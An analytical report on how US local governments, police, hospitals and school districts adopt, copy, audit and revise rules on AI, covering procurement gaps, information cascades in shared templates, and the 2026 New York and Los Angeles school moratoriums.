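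Skipping the test can have serious consequences. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes an outside check on Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance. This means that, given one patient who will develop sepsis and one who won't, it assigns the higher risk to the right patient 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital with a good policy on AI accuracy could still miss this unless somebody ran the model on its own patients.

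The published figures on testing cover predictive AI, but hospitals' use of generative AI has grown much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 73% of hospitals used it to write notes from recordings of patients' visits. A committee that can check a risk score against what later happened to the patient may have no method for checking generated text.

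### Police reports and city inventories

Compliance is harder to check in policing, because the usual evidence that an officer reviewed an AI-drafted report is the officer's own statement. Bozeman's policy, for example, requires officers to include that statement in the report. The statement doesn't show whether the officer compared the draft with the video or only skimmed it.

An auditor could learn more by comparing the software's first draft with the report the officer filed. If most drafts go through almost unchanged, either the software is very good or the officers aren't reading closely. Checking a sample of reports against the body-camera footage would show which. This only works if the department keeps the draft. California's law on AI in police reports requires departments to keep it for as long as they keep the report, which makes officers' duty to review drafts much easier to audit.

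City inventories have a different weakness. A city can list only the systems it knows about. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In some of those cities, the people responsible for governing AI couldn't see which tools their colleagues were using. An inventory there would contain whatever departments chose to report.

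A city could check its inventory of AI tools against purchasing-card records and network traffic. If 40 employees open a chatbot every morning and the inventory omits it, the inventory is symbolic. Coates' Canons recommends asking departments what they use before drafting a policy, including what information staff enter and whether they use personal accounts. The answers would also give the city a baseline for judging whether the policy changed anything.

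### How AI arrives without a decision

Most local policies tell employees what to do when they use AI, so they work best when an employee knowingly uses an AI tool. Much of the AI in local government enters in other ways. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) describes three: staff open free or very cheap accounts, suppliers add AI features to software the government already has, and contractors use AI to do the work the government hired them for.

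Ordinary purchasing rules can miss risky AI products that cost little or nothing. In a full purchase, the city publishes its requirements, staff score the bids, and lawyers negotiate a contract, so there are several chances to ask about bias or data. Employees can skip most of these steps and pay with a government card when a product costs less than a set amount, which varies by city. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the thresholds exist to sort projects by risk, using price as the guide. That makes some sense for furniture and vehicles, but a free chatbot falls below every threshold, however sensitive the records that staff paste into it.

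One interviewee described an employee who used a free transcription tool that had no proper consent process for collecting data. The tool could have passed residents' information or confidential government business to the vendor, which could then use it to improve its models. Because the tool was free, the city's purchasing process would not have flagged it. Gifts raise the same problem, and Johnson and colleagues mention that the software company Palantir donated predictive policing technology to New Orleans.

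Cities can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which is known as piggybacking. This saves a small city a good deal of work, but the city often accepts the terms as they stand. The GovAI Coalition's contract addendum only helps if someone negotiates, and its FactSheet only helps if someone asks for bids. Most of the seven cities planned to use only selected parts of the coalition's templates.

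Upgrades are probably the hardest route to control. Years after a town signs a contract, a button for drafting replies may appear in its email program or records system. No employee has asked for an AI tool, so a clause requiring approval for new tools may never apply. Among hospitals that use generative AI to write messages to patients, 77% get it only from the company that supplies their electronic records, according to Richwine and colleagues.

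Some cities have closed part of the gap. Three of the seven had IT staff review AI separately, which can cover free tools as well as purchases. One ran its review through a central purchasing system that every department had used for years, and an employee there was fairly confident they would catch any AI system that came through it. Another city required a contract and a review even for donations. But in a third city, departments such as the police could buy their own technology without consulting IT. Johnson and colleagues' sample leans towards large cities, and even their "small" category goes up to 200,000 residents. A borough with no IT department would struggle to copy any of these arrangements.

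### When the rule and the practice differ

If staff don't follow a rule, a town can't learn much from its results about whether the rule works. Suppose again that 4% of AI-assisted letters contain a false statement, and that a proper review would halve this to 2%. If staff review only 30% of the letters, the rate falls to 3.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, a city would need to check about 15,500 letters written with the review duty in place and 15,500 written without it, compared with about 1,140 of each if everyone complied. Most towns would see no difference and might drop a clause that works.

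A city that records how many letters staff actually review can correct for this. If it introduced the duty in randomly chosen departments, it could divide the fall in errors by the increase in the share of letters reviewed, much as Hjort and colleagues adjusted for the Brazilian mayors who stayed away. Here, dividing a fall of 0.6 points by 0.3 gives 2 points, the effect of a real review. The city would still need the larger sample.

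Low compliance can also hide a bad rule. Suppose a town copies a clause requiring the IT director to approve every AI-assisted email. The clause is unworkable, so staff ignore it from the first week, and nobody complains. Three years later, a neighbouring town looking for a policy to adopt finds one that has apparently been in force all that time without trouble.

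## How does a mistake in a shared template spread?

When towns adopt a clause because their neighbours have it, the result can be an information cascade, in which each town copies the one before it regardless of what its own officials think. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated that cascades settle on the wrong choice surprisingly often, even though nobody in their model is careless.

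### Four towns and one clause

Suppose a clause requires the IT director to approve every new AI tool, and it is equally likely to be worth having or not. Towns decide on it one after another. Officials in each town investigate and form a view that is right with probability p, which is greater than one half. They can see what earlier towns decided but not what officials there thought.

Ashton decides first and follows its own view. Burford's officials can work out Ashton's view from its decision. If they agree, they make the same decision. If they disagree, the two equally reliable opinions cancel out, and in the model they toss a coin.

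Now suppose both towns adopt the clause, and officials in Colby, the next town, think it is a bad idea. If the clause is good, the chance of all this happening is p × (1 + p)/2 × (1 − p): Ashton was right, Burford adopted because it was right or because of the coin, and Colby is wrong. If the clause is bad, the chance is (1 − p) × (2 − p)/2 × p. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

probability that the clause is good = (1 + p) / 3

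With p at 0.7, this probability is 57%. It is above one half whenever p is above one half, so Colby's officials do best to adopt the clause against their own judgement. Denham's officials, who decide next, know that Colby's officials would have adopted it whatever their own judgement. They therefore learn nothing from Colby's decision, face the same calculation and adopt the clause too, as does every later town. Two early refusals start a run of refusals in the same way.

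If Ashton and Burford decide differently, their views must have been opposite. The two views cancel out, so Colby decides as if nobody had gone before. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes, compares this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one side is two points ahead.

The chance of ending up in a wrong run follows from a single pair of towns. Both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, both choose rightly with probability p(1 + p)/2, and they split with probability p(1 − p). A split only passes the problem to the next pair, so we need to know how often a pair that agrees is wrong:

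P(wrong) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.7, both towns in a pair choose wrongly 19.5% of the time, both choose correctly 59.5% of the time, and they split the other 21%. The wrong choice therefore locks in with probability 0.195 / 0.79, or about 25%. The chance that no run has started after ten towns is only 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

A town that ignored all the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a thousand earlier towns has improved its chances by only five percentage points. If those thousand towns had instead pooled their independent views and gone with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Even if each view were right only 55% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand. Pooling also helps when there are very few towns.

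| How often a town's own view is right | One town alone is wrong | A long line of towns ends up wrong | Three towns that share their views are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Three clerks who phone each other before deciding will therefore do better than any number of officials who decide in turn and only read each other's policies.

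A well-informed leader can make the others more likely to be wrong. Suppose Ashton is a large city whose view is right 72% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Burford now trusts Ashton's view above its own even when they disagree, so the whole line copies Ashton and is wrong 28% of the time instead of 25%. The city would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the others to benefit from its going first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. An association of towns could do something similar by asking its smallest members for their views before the large city presents its policy.

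### What visible results change

A run of copied choices is fragile because little evidence supports it. Suppose 500 towns have adopted the clause and p is 0.7. Only the two decisions that started the run carry information about the clause, and they make it 75% likely to be good. Then one town publishes an unfavourable audit that is no more reliable than a single town's opinion. The chance that the clause is good falls to 57%. A town whose own view is also unfavourable now puts it at 36% and refuses. A town with a favourable view still adopts, so decisions depend on local judgement again and later towns can learn from them.

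Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public evidence of this kind affects a line of 1,000 people choosing in turn, whose own views are right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, 81% of lines end in a run of right choices. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 choosers, and to 98% with ten. If public evidence keeps arriving, people eventually settle on the right choice, but Bikhchandani and colleagues call this long-run result only moderate grounds for optimism.

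Evidence that arrives early and then stops is less useful. If an association publishes the results of one small pilot before any town has chosen, and the pilot is slightly more reliable than a town's own view, every town will follow the pilot instead of using its local knowledge.

Towns can also all settle on a mediocre rule even when every town publishes its results. Suppose clause A is worth either 1 or −1 and clause B either 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. If an early town tries A and gets 1, a later town that knows nothing about B will also choose A, because B is worth 0 on average. Every town after it does the same, so nobody finds out whether B is worth 2, though there is an even chance that it is. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey uses this example to show that published results don't guarantee the best outcome.

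### Waiting for somebody else to try it

A town that tries out a clause takes a risk, and every other town can also use the public evidence it produces. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008), governments choose between policies whose ideological position they know but whose effectiveness they don't. The paper compares a version of the model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other's experiments. According to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes, the main difference is that fewer governments are willing to experiment when they can watch others, because they have less reason to take the risk themselves.

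Suppose a monthly check on AI-written letters has an even chance of working, and that if it works in one town it works in all. A town that uses it gains 3 a year if it works and loses 5 a year if it doesn't. After one town tries it for a year, that town and its neighbours know whether it works. A lone town expects to lose 1 in the first year and gain 1.5 in the second, because it keeps the check only if it works. Its expected total is a gain of 0.5, so it goes ahead. A town whose neighbour goes ahead can wait, lose nothing in the first year and still expect to gain 1.5 in the second.

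Each town would therefore rather wait, as long as another town tries. If towns decide separately, they reach a balance when each is indifferent between trying and waiting, which happens when the chance that at least one other town tries is one third. The lone town always tried, but the chance that nobody tries is then 44% with two towns and 64% with ten, even though one trial would have served all ten.

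Towns might also choose rules that don't suit their neighbours, so that the neighbours gain less by waiting for the results. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models districts that do this deliberately. A town clerk seems unlikely to draft an odd disclosure clause for that reason. But places also learn less from each other when they differ for other reasons. A borough, for example, can't learn much from a trial of a rule that depends on San Francisco's IT department.

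Volden and colleagues also use their two versions to show how independent adoption can look like learning. Suppose only moderate governments are willing to try a new policy, and each keeps it only if it works at home. Similar governments will then adopt the policy at about the same time, and it will last where it succeeds, even if none of them has looked at the others. Much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have arisen this way. *Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam, 2016) uses computer simulations to compare adoption patterns among independent and social learners, to help researchers tell the two apart.

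### How well the models fit a town hall

The cascade model fits local AI rules quite well in some respects. Councils act one after another, small towns have weak information, and a neighbour's policy is much easier to find than its effects. Copying a template whole also fits the model, because it is a yes-or-no choice that hides how sure the council was. Cascades generally don't form when people can adjust their actions slightly to match slight changes in belief, because later observers can then infer those beliefs. Neighbours therefore learn something about what officials think when a district rewrites part of a template, but almost nothing when it only fills in its name.

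Seeing the reasons behind a text would help more, but suppliers don't always make them easy to find. Eagly and Schwartz report that Lexipol, which sells police manuals, writes "guide sheets" to help departments decide whether to customise a policy. Its executives conceded that the sheets were a "well-kept secret" because subscribers had trouble reaching them online, and a detective at one subscribing department had never heard of them.

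The simple model also assumes that the right choice is the same for every town, but a clause that needs an IT director may be right for a city and useless in a borough with four employees. A run of adoptions that started correctly among cities can therefore become a mistake when smaller towns copy it. The model further assumes that each town forms its view independently. If officials in 40 towns attended the same webinar or asked the same chatbot the same question, pooling their opinions may amount to counting one opinion 40 times.

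Real conformity may also be harder to break than the model suggests. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that where penalties or the advantages of a common standard keep people in line, uniform behaviour grows stronger with each new adopter. State deadlines and shared vendor forms have that effect, and norms can too. Gilardi describes research suggesting that a norm reaches a tipping point once about a third of the potential adopters accept it, after which its opponents have to make the case against it. One bad audit would probably do little to dislodge a clause that people had come to expect of a responsible town.

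The free-riding model assumes that a government that tries a policy finds out whether it works, but most towns that adopt an AI rule don't measure the results. Neighbours who wait therefore learn nothing about whether the rule works, however many towns go first. Mandates such as Ohio's make towns stop waiting but don't add any measurement.

### One flaw in 820 places

Towns that use the same template share its faults, even if they chose it for good reasons. Suppose 1,000 local bodies each write their own AI policy, and each has a 10% chance of leaving out a clause it needs, such as one on AI notetakers in confidential meetings. About 100 bodies will lack the clause, and the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130 because the bodies make their mistakes independently.

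Now suppose 800 of them adopt a template from more careful drafters, who have only a 2% chance of missing the clause. The other 200 still write their own. On average, 800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.10 = 36 bodies lack the clause, about a third as many as before. But the actual number will almost never be 36, because the 800 adopters either all have the clause or all lack it. There is a 98% chance that the template is sound and about 20 bodies lack the clause, and a 2% chance that the template is flawed and about 820 do.

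The template clearly benefits a resident of any one town that uses it, because it lowers the risk there from 10% to 2%. Whether it is better overall depends on whether many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out. They may well do more harm if one careless vendor can exploit the same gap in 820 places, or if the state has only a few people who can help towns deal with a leak. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of bodies that fail, so that twice as many failures do four times the damage. The expected harm is then about 10,100 units with 1,000 separate policies and 13,900 with the template, so the template is worse even though fewer bodies fail on average.

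Using two templates would be better than either arrangement. If 400 bodies used each, and the drafters worked independently with the same 2% risk of producing a flawed template, the average would still be 36, but the expected harm would fall to about 7,600 because both templates would rarely be flawed at once. The benefit disappears if one supplier borrowed from the other or the same people advised both.

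A shared omission is also harder to notice. The obvious check for a small town is to compare its policy with its neighbours', but this works less well the more common the mistake is. When everyone writes their own policy and 90% include the clause, a town that compares its text with three others chosen at random has a 99.9% chance of finding the clause in at least one of them. When 82% lack the clause, the chance is 45%.

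### How long a repair takes

Good evidence can persuade a town to refuse a bad clause, but the clause stays in the handbooks of towns that already have it. Suppose 800 towns use the flawed template, 30% of them review their handbooks each year, and every review finds and fixes the flaw. After t years, the share of towns that still have the flaw would be 0.7ᵗ, which is 70% after one year, 49% after two and 34%, or about 270 towns, after three. It would take seven years for the share to fall below one in ten.

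This is optimistic because it assumes that a different 30% might review their text each year. If the same well-run bodies do it every time, the other 70% never fix the flaw. Reviewers can also miss it. If they spot it only half the time, 61% of the bodies still have it after three years.

A supplier that could update every copy could remove the flaw everywhere at once. If it reached 70% of the copies and the other 30% depended on their own reviews, about 10% of all copies (0.3 × 0.34) would still have the flaw after three years. But a supplier of free templates rarely knows who has pasted in its text, and when a document has no version history, as with most state guidance for schools, a town can't easily tell whether its copy is out of date.

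Paid updates help with this, though departments can turn them down. Lexipol charges separately for its updating service after the first year. It quoted the 127-officer police department in Simi Valley, California, $13,250 for updates and daily training bulletins, according to Eagly and Schwartz.

An error in Lexipol's immigration policy gives a rough idea of how long corrections can take to spread. The policy let officers detain people they reasonably suspected of having entered the country illegally, and count poor English towards that suspicion. A California law barred local police from this kind of immigration enforcement from the start of 2018, and Lexipol revised its text on 15 February. Oakland Reporter's *Some CA police policies allow immigration enforcement contradicting state law* (2019) found the old text still on eight police agencies' websites in June 2019, sixteen months after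 the revision. Five of the eight said they had corrected their internal manual but not the public copy. The Port of Los Angeles police, who didn't answer, had posted a copy of the old wording dated July 2018. Eight is a small share of Lexipol's customers in California, where it claims 95% of agencies, but a search of websites misses manuals kept offline.

### The case for uniform text, and the case against

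The best argument for shared text is that more people can run into its faults. Suppose a flaw causes a visible incident, such as a lawsuit, on average once per 100 years of use by a town. The flaw could easily go unnoticed for a lifetime if only one town had it, but 800 towns can expect eight incidents a year, the first after about six weeks. All of them can then use the same correction.

In Washington State, a Spokane officer held a man after a traffic collision until the U.S. Border Patrol collected him. The man sued, and the city paid $49,000 and agreed to revise its policy, which came from Lexipol. University of Washington's *ACLU of WA and NWIRP Warn Police Departments of Faulty Immigration Policies* (2018) describes how two civil rights groups then wrote to police agencies across the state, warning that the same text could expose them to liability too. The groups could send one letter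 because most agencies in the state used Lexipol. If every agency had written its own policy, the groups would have had to read each one to check for the same fault.

The letter worked as a warning only because the lawyers knew whose text it was. A department that had copied the paragraph from a neighbour and removed the copyright line might not have realised that the letter applied to it. Somebody also has to notice the fault, which is easier when the text contains something strange. Route Fifty's *Arizona police procedures exposed in massive policy database hack* (2025) describes a leaked Phoenix police manual, possibly a draft, in which new officers swear to uphold the constitution of Oregon. A missing clause is harder to notice than an error like that, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

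The leak itself shows the risk of depending on one supplier, since it exposed documents from police, sheriff's and fire departments across Arizona at once. The departments that answered reporters' questions hadn't known about the leak.

Another argument against uniform text is that it leaves the supplier to decide whether there is a mistake. In April 2017 the ACLU of Southern California and other groups demanded that Lexipol remove the immigration wording, naming seven of the cities whose police used it. Lexipol replied that the policy was constitutionally sound, and revised the text only after the state passed a new law. Lexipol could have fixed the policy for hundreds of departments at once, but its refusal left the wording in place in every department that wasn't willing to edit it. Laguna Beach, one of the seven cities, still had the old wording on its website two years after the letter.

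Lexipol also had less reason to hurry than its customers did. Under its contracts, the local government pays when a court finds a policy unlawful, according to the ACLU of Washington, so Spokane's taxpayers covered the settlement. Customers may also stop looking for faults because they think the supplier is doing it. Menlo Park's police chief told Oakland Reporter that he doesn't update the policy for every new law and waits for Lexipol instead. He had helped draft the city's 2017 ordinance on immigration enforcement, but the department's written policy didn't change until Lexipol's did.

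Law firms have far more money and expertise than a school boards association, but they also neglect their templates. Nyarko (2021), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, studied hundreds of thousands of commercial agreements that companies had reported to the U.S. financial regulator. Only 44% had a clause saying which court will hear a dispute, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell, although 75% had one saying which state's law applies. Whether a contract included the court clause depended almost entirely on the template behind its first draft, and Nyarko found no evidence that law firms revised their templates when the costs and benefits of the clause changed. The parties may not have lost much, since courts have default rules for contracts without the clause, but a town whose policy doesn't mention notetakers often has no default to fall back on.

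A very small body is still no safer writing its own policy, since nobody would warn it about the gaps. The danger of mass failure comes mostly from having a single source and no list of who uses it, and an association could fix both at little cost. It could keep a register of adopters and send them corrections. If it also tested each new clause by giving members one of two versions at random, a flaw in one version would reach only half of them, and the other half would already be using the replacement.

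## Do local bodies correct or drop AI rules that fail?

A flawed clause stays in a town's handbook until someone there decides to remove it. Researchers who study policy diffusion have paid much less attention to that decision than to adoption, and the data they usually use can't show it. In Shipan and Volden's study of smoking rules in 675 cities, a city left the data once it passed its first rule of a given type, so they couldn't see whether it later repealed or rewrote the rule.

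### Why governments give up a policy

Volden's article "Failures" (2016) finds signs that American states learn from one another's mistakes, based on the welfare rules they set after the 1996 federal reform. Shipan and Volden's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021), also about states, is less optimistic. It argues that good policies prevail when officials can see the results of experiments, have time to learn from them, and have the expertise and incentives to do so.

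Local AI rules rarely meet these conditions. There are too few evaluations and too few staff to read them. Managers also have little incentive to reopen a policy, since doing so means admitting that something was wrong with it, and leaving it alone attracts no attention.

Schools can keep a programme long after the evidence has turned against it, as they did with the drug-education programme D.A.R.E. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983, sending uniformed officers into classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs, and at its height about three quarters of American school districts used it. In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues combined eight evaluations and found that it reduced drug use by an average of 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if half of the pupils without the programme scored above a given level of drug use, about 48% of those with it would.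 Donald Lynam and colleagues followed about 1,000 pupils in Kentucky for ten years and reported in 1999 that those who had taken D.A.R.E. used drugs no less than those who had taken ordinary drug lessons.

Many districts kept D.A.R.E. anyway. Carol Weiss and colleagues interviewed school officials and found that some had never expected the lessons to prevent drug use and valued them for bringing police and children together. Others thought that national evaluations didn't apply to their own schools. Funding rules led many districts to drop it. From 1998 the federal education department required districts to spend its drug-prevention grants on programmes backed by research, and D.A.R.E. was missing from the lists of approved programmes. Weiss and colleagues called this "imposed use" of evidence. Diffusion research would class it as coercion, with the funder basing its demands on evidence.

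The supplier also changed its product, though slowly. After a redesigned curriculum left some pupils slightly more likely to smoke and drink, D.A.R.E. switched in 2009 to *keepin' it REAL*, a programme developed by university researchers. That was 15 years after Ennett's review. In theory, ordinary handbook reviews would clear a shared flaw from nine towns in ten in about half that time. D.A.R.E.'s single decision changed lessons across the country, but the best evidence for the new programme came from seventh-graders in Phoenix, and D.A.R.E. also taught it to younger children elsewhere.

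A school board that adopted an AI policy mainly to reassure parents could likewise keep it after a study showed that teachers ignore it.

### New York's second ban

New York City's school system, the country's largest, has now restricted AI for pupils twice. It first blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, weeks after Los Angeles did, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. According to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), New York's chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot by May, and the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy by August. Four months is too short to measure much, so New York probably had no results to go on when it imposed the ban or when it dropped it.

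The second reversal began on 24 March 2026, when New York City Public Schools (2026) announced guidance on AI for educators and school leaders. The guidance sorted uses by traffic-light colours and put almost all pupil use under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition for a ban. News 12 reported that the organisers cited the guidance's statement that nobody fully understands the long-term effects on how children learn. By late May the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). In June, 29 of the City Council's 51 members asked for an immediate pause. The city then delayed its final guidance and, in July, paused software purchases.

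On 2 September New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children. The city also said it would switch off the AI in more than 38 programs that schools already used. Schools will lose any product whose AI can't be turned off, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

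The campaign clearly led the city to reverse its policy. Council members credited parents' petitions and emails, and Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, writes that parents forced the change. The March guidelines did tell teachers not to use AI to determine grades, so Hidalgo overstates in writing that they restricted nothing. A change of mayor doesn't explain the reversal, because Mamdani was already in office in March.

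Evidence played a smaller part. Mamdani said he had not yet seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. That is a fair reason for caution, but the city hadn't measured harm in its own schools either. Officials admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Research from elsewhere is mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) mentions studies in which personalised AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking.

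As a useful by-product, the city now has a list of the products it is discontinuing and the five it allows. Reporters pointed out at the announcement that no list of the AI in use had existed earlier in the summer.

### Will New York learn anything from its pause?

New York City has promised to base its decision on results. A Technology in Schools Coalition of educators, parents, pupils, officials and others will assess the moratorium and publish recommendations, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Mamdani said he chose a one-year moratorium, instead of the two years campaigners wanted, partly to leave time to evaluate the policy. The AIM Coalition, which campaigned for the moratorium, complains that the policy lacks metrics for judging tools.

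The moratorium will be hard to evaluate because it began in every elementary and middle school at once, leaving no group of the city's schools that carried on as before for comparison. If reading scores rise next summer, the cause might be the removal of chatbots, the new limits on screen time or a better reading curriculum.

The high school pilots could yield much better evidence. Up to 50,000 students may use five approved tools, in at most five classes per school. If they split evenly, each tool would reach about 400 classes of 25. If officials chose those classes at random and compared them with 400 others from the same pool, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation, assuming a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes. Few school districts could run a test that precise. But the announcement doesn't mention choosing classes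 at random, and if schools pick their most enthusiastic teachers, the comparison will mostly reflect differences between teachers.

### Los Angeles changes its rule without telling the board

The Los Angeles school district had allowed pupils aged 13 and over to use approved AI tools after lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. In June 2026 the school board voted unanimously to limit screen time, after a campaign by the parent and teacher group Schools Beyond Screens. Senior administrators then barred all pupils from using generative AI on district devices, acting on their own authority and in the spirit of that vote.

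The LAUSD board learned of the moratorium on student AI use on 2 September, at the first meeting of its committee on AI. In *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, Blume (2026) reports that one member said she had thought last year's policy still applied. Another didn't object to the ban but was uncomfortable that the board hadn't authorised it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium also learned that one was already in place.

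The district says the restriction will last while it reviews how AI is used in teaching and what safeguards are needed. The committee is due to make recommendations by the end of the school year. An earlier failure may also have made officials wary. In 2024 the district switched off "Ed", a custom chatbot, within months of launching it. Education Week (2024) reported that the company that built it, under a contract worth up to $6 million, had furloughed most of its staff and that a whistleblower had raised privacy concerns. But in 2026 administrators cited the screen-time vote, and the chatbot's failure doesn't explain why they waited two years.

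Los Angeles already had its moratorium in force when New York announced its own, but confirmed it only hours afterwards. A diffusion researcher who relied on the announcements would wrongly record the second-largest district as following the largest within a day. A search of published policies would have missed the Los Angeles rule, because the district hadn't publicised it.

### Did other districts follow?

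The two decisions covered about 980,000 children, and news of them spread quickly. Sequeira (2026) reported in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* that smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, while some allowed approved platforms under a teacher's supervision. The article doesn't date these steps, so some may have come before September.

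*Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026), a short post on the Maryland counties' blog Conduit Street, summarises the article for local officials but leaves out detail. It says the districts in those five states "have put other bans in place". An official who read only the summary would think that more places had banned AI than the article supports, and would learn nothing about how any of the bans had worked.

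Chicago is the most obvious city to follow, but its campaign was under way before September. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a non-profit, asked candidates for the city's school board to sign a pledge that includes a three-year moratorium on generative AI. The ban would cover teachers as well as pupils (Koumpilova, 2026, *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?*). On the group's scorecard before the November election, *CPS Board Candidates*, 24 candidates had signed, one had refused and 21 hadn't answered. At least one had signed by 3 August, a month before New York or Los Angeles announced anything.

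By early December Chicago had no moratorium, and the members elected in November don't take their seats until January. The district had instead promised filters to block the AI summaries in Google searches. Kelleher (2026), in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, notes that Los Angeles had already done this. Chicago staff planned to update the filter, test it for a week, then apply it across the district. Adopting the filter looks more like learning than copying a moratorium would, because officials can see within days whether a filter works.

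Campaign groups link many of these places. A Chicago group that also uses the name Schools Beyond Screens helped run the pledge scorecard. In April 2026 more than 250 experts and organisations signed a statement calling for a five-year pause on AI for pupils. On the web page for its model policy, the Parabola Center now writes that New York and Los Angeles both reversed course after local advocacy. Boards elsewhere can therefore receive a ready-made policy along with news of the two cities' decisions, much as earlier boards received permissive templates.

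Rules in large districts can also affect places that adopt no new rule. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Education Week (2026) that restrictions can push companies to remove the most problematic features from their products. If a supplier adds an off switch to keep New York's business, a small district that uses the same reading program may get the switch too, though someone there will need to know it exists.

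Lifting the moratoriums may be harder than lifting the ChatGPT bans of 2023. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback, which is plausible now that coalitions have formed to defend the restrictions. That opposition will protect the moratoriums from vendors' lobbying, but it could also keep them in place despite good evidence that a particular tool helps children learn.

### Seattle and Boston revise their own rules

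Seattle comes closer to correcting a rule through experience. It adopted its first AI policy in 2023, ran nearly 40 pilots and projects, and issued a second policy in autumn 2025. Smart Cities Dive quotes the city's chief technology officer as saying that the new version builds on lessons from those pilots. The additions include training for city staff and a method for evaluating AI tools, and the pilots might well have shown the need for both.

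Other additions have less to do with the pilots. Seattle's new policy bans emotion analysis and social scoring, as San José's does, and bars connecting AI to weapons systems. It seems unlikely that Seattle banned social scoring after trying it, so it may well have borrowed that clause. A single revision can therefore combine learning with borrowing. The pilots also tested tools, not the 2023 rules, so they may have shown officials what was missing from the policy without showing whether staff followed the rest of it.

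Boston surveyed its workforce in spring 2025 as it prepared to update its May 2023 guidelines. According to Route Fifty's *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers*, 60% of those surveyed used AI at least once a week and 78% wanted to learn more about generative AI. Most used it to draft memos, proofread emails, analyse data or write code. One department made a short video on rubbish disposal for about $30 in AI credits after getting a quote of around $20,000.

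Boston learned from the survey how its staff's habits had changed, which is a sensible reason to revise guidelines written in the first months after ChatGPT appeared. The survey gives less evidence of how often anyone broke the old guidelines or whether following them prevented mistakes. Towns that copied the 2023 text may still have wording that Boston has decided to update.

Both cities seem to have reopened their rules without a scandal or a court order. Unlike most local governments, both have innovation or technology staff whose job includes AI. In Lebanon, New Hampshire, a much smaller city, the chief innovation officer told Route Fifty that guidelines are easier to change than a policy, so the city can use them to warn staff against a particular feature that lacks protection. The drawback is that officials can make such changes without a public vote, as the Los Angeles administrators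 did.

### Scandals and police technology

Police technology has a longer record of reversals, some towards looser rules and some towards stricter ones. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed police to use it for violent crimes in July 2022, after killings rose. The argument for the change was about crime, not any measurement of the ban's effects. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, and in 2022 it replaced that law with one that allows its use under conditions.

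Chicago had better evidence about ShotSpotter, which uses microphones and software to detect gunfire. The city's inspector general reported in August 2021 that officers found evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of its alerts. The city didn't drop the system until September 2024, after Brandon Johnson had promised to do so while running for mayor. As with D.A.R.E., people with power over the budget took years to act on an unfavourable evaluation.

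Local bodies acted faster when an AI tool ran into legal trouble. Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates and use AI to identify vehicles. In August 2025 an Illinois state audit found that the company had given federal border agents access to Illinois data, in violation of state law. Evanston ended its contract within days. Oak Park, another Chicago suburb, had voted earlier that month to cancel its contract, and Austin had let its contract lapse in June amid worries about immigration enforcement.

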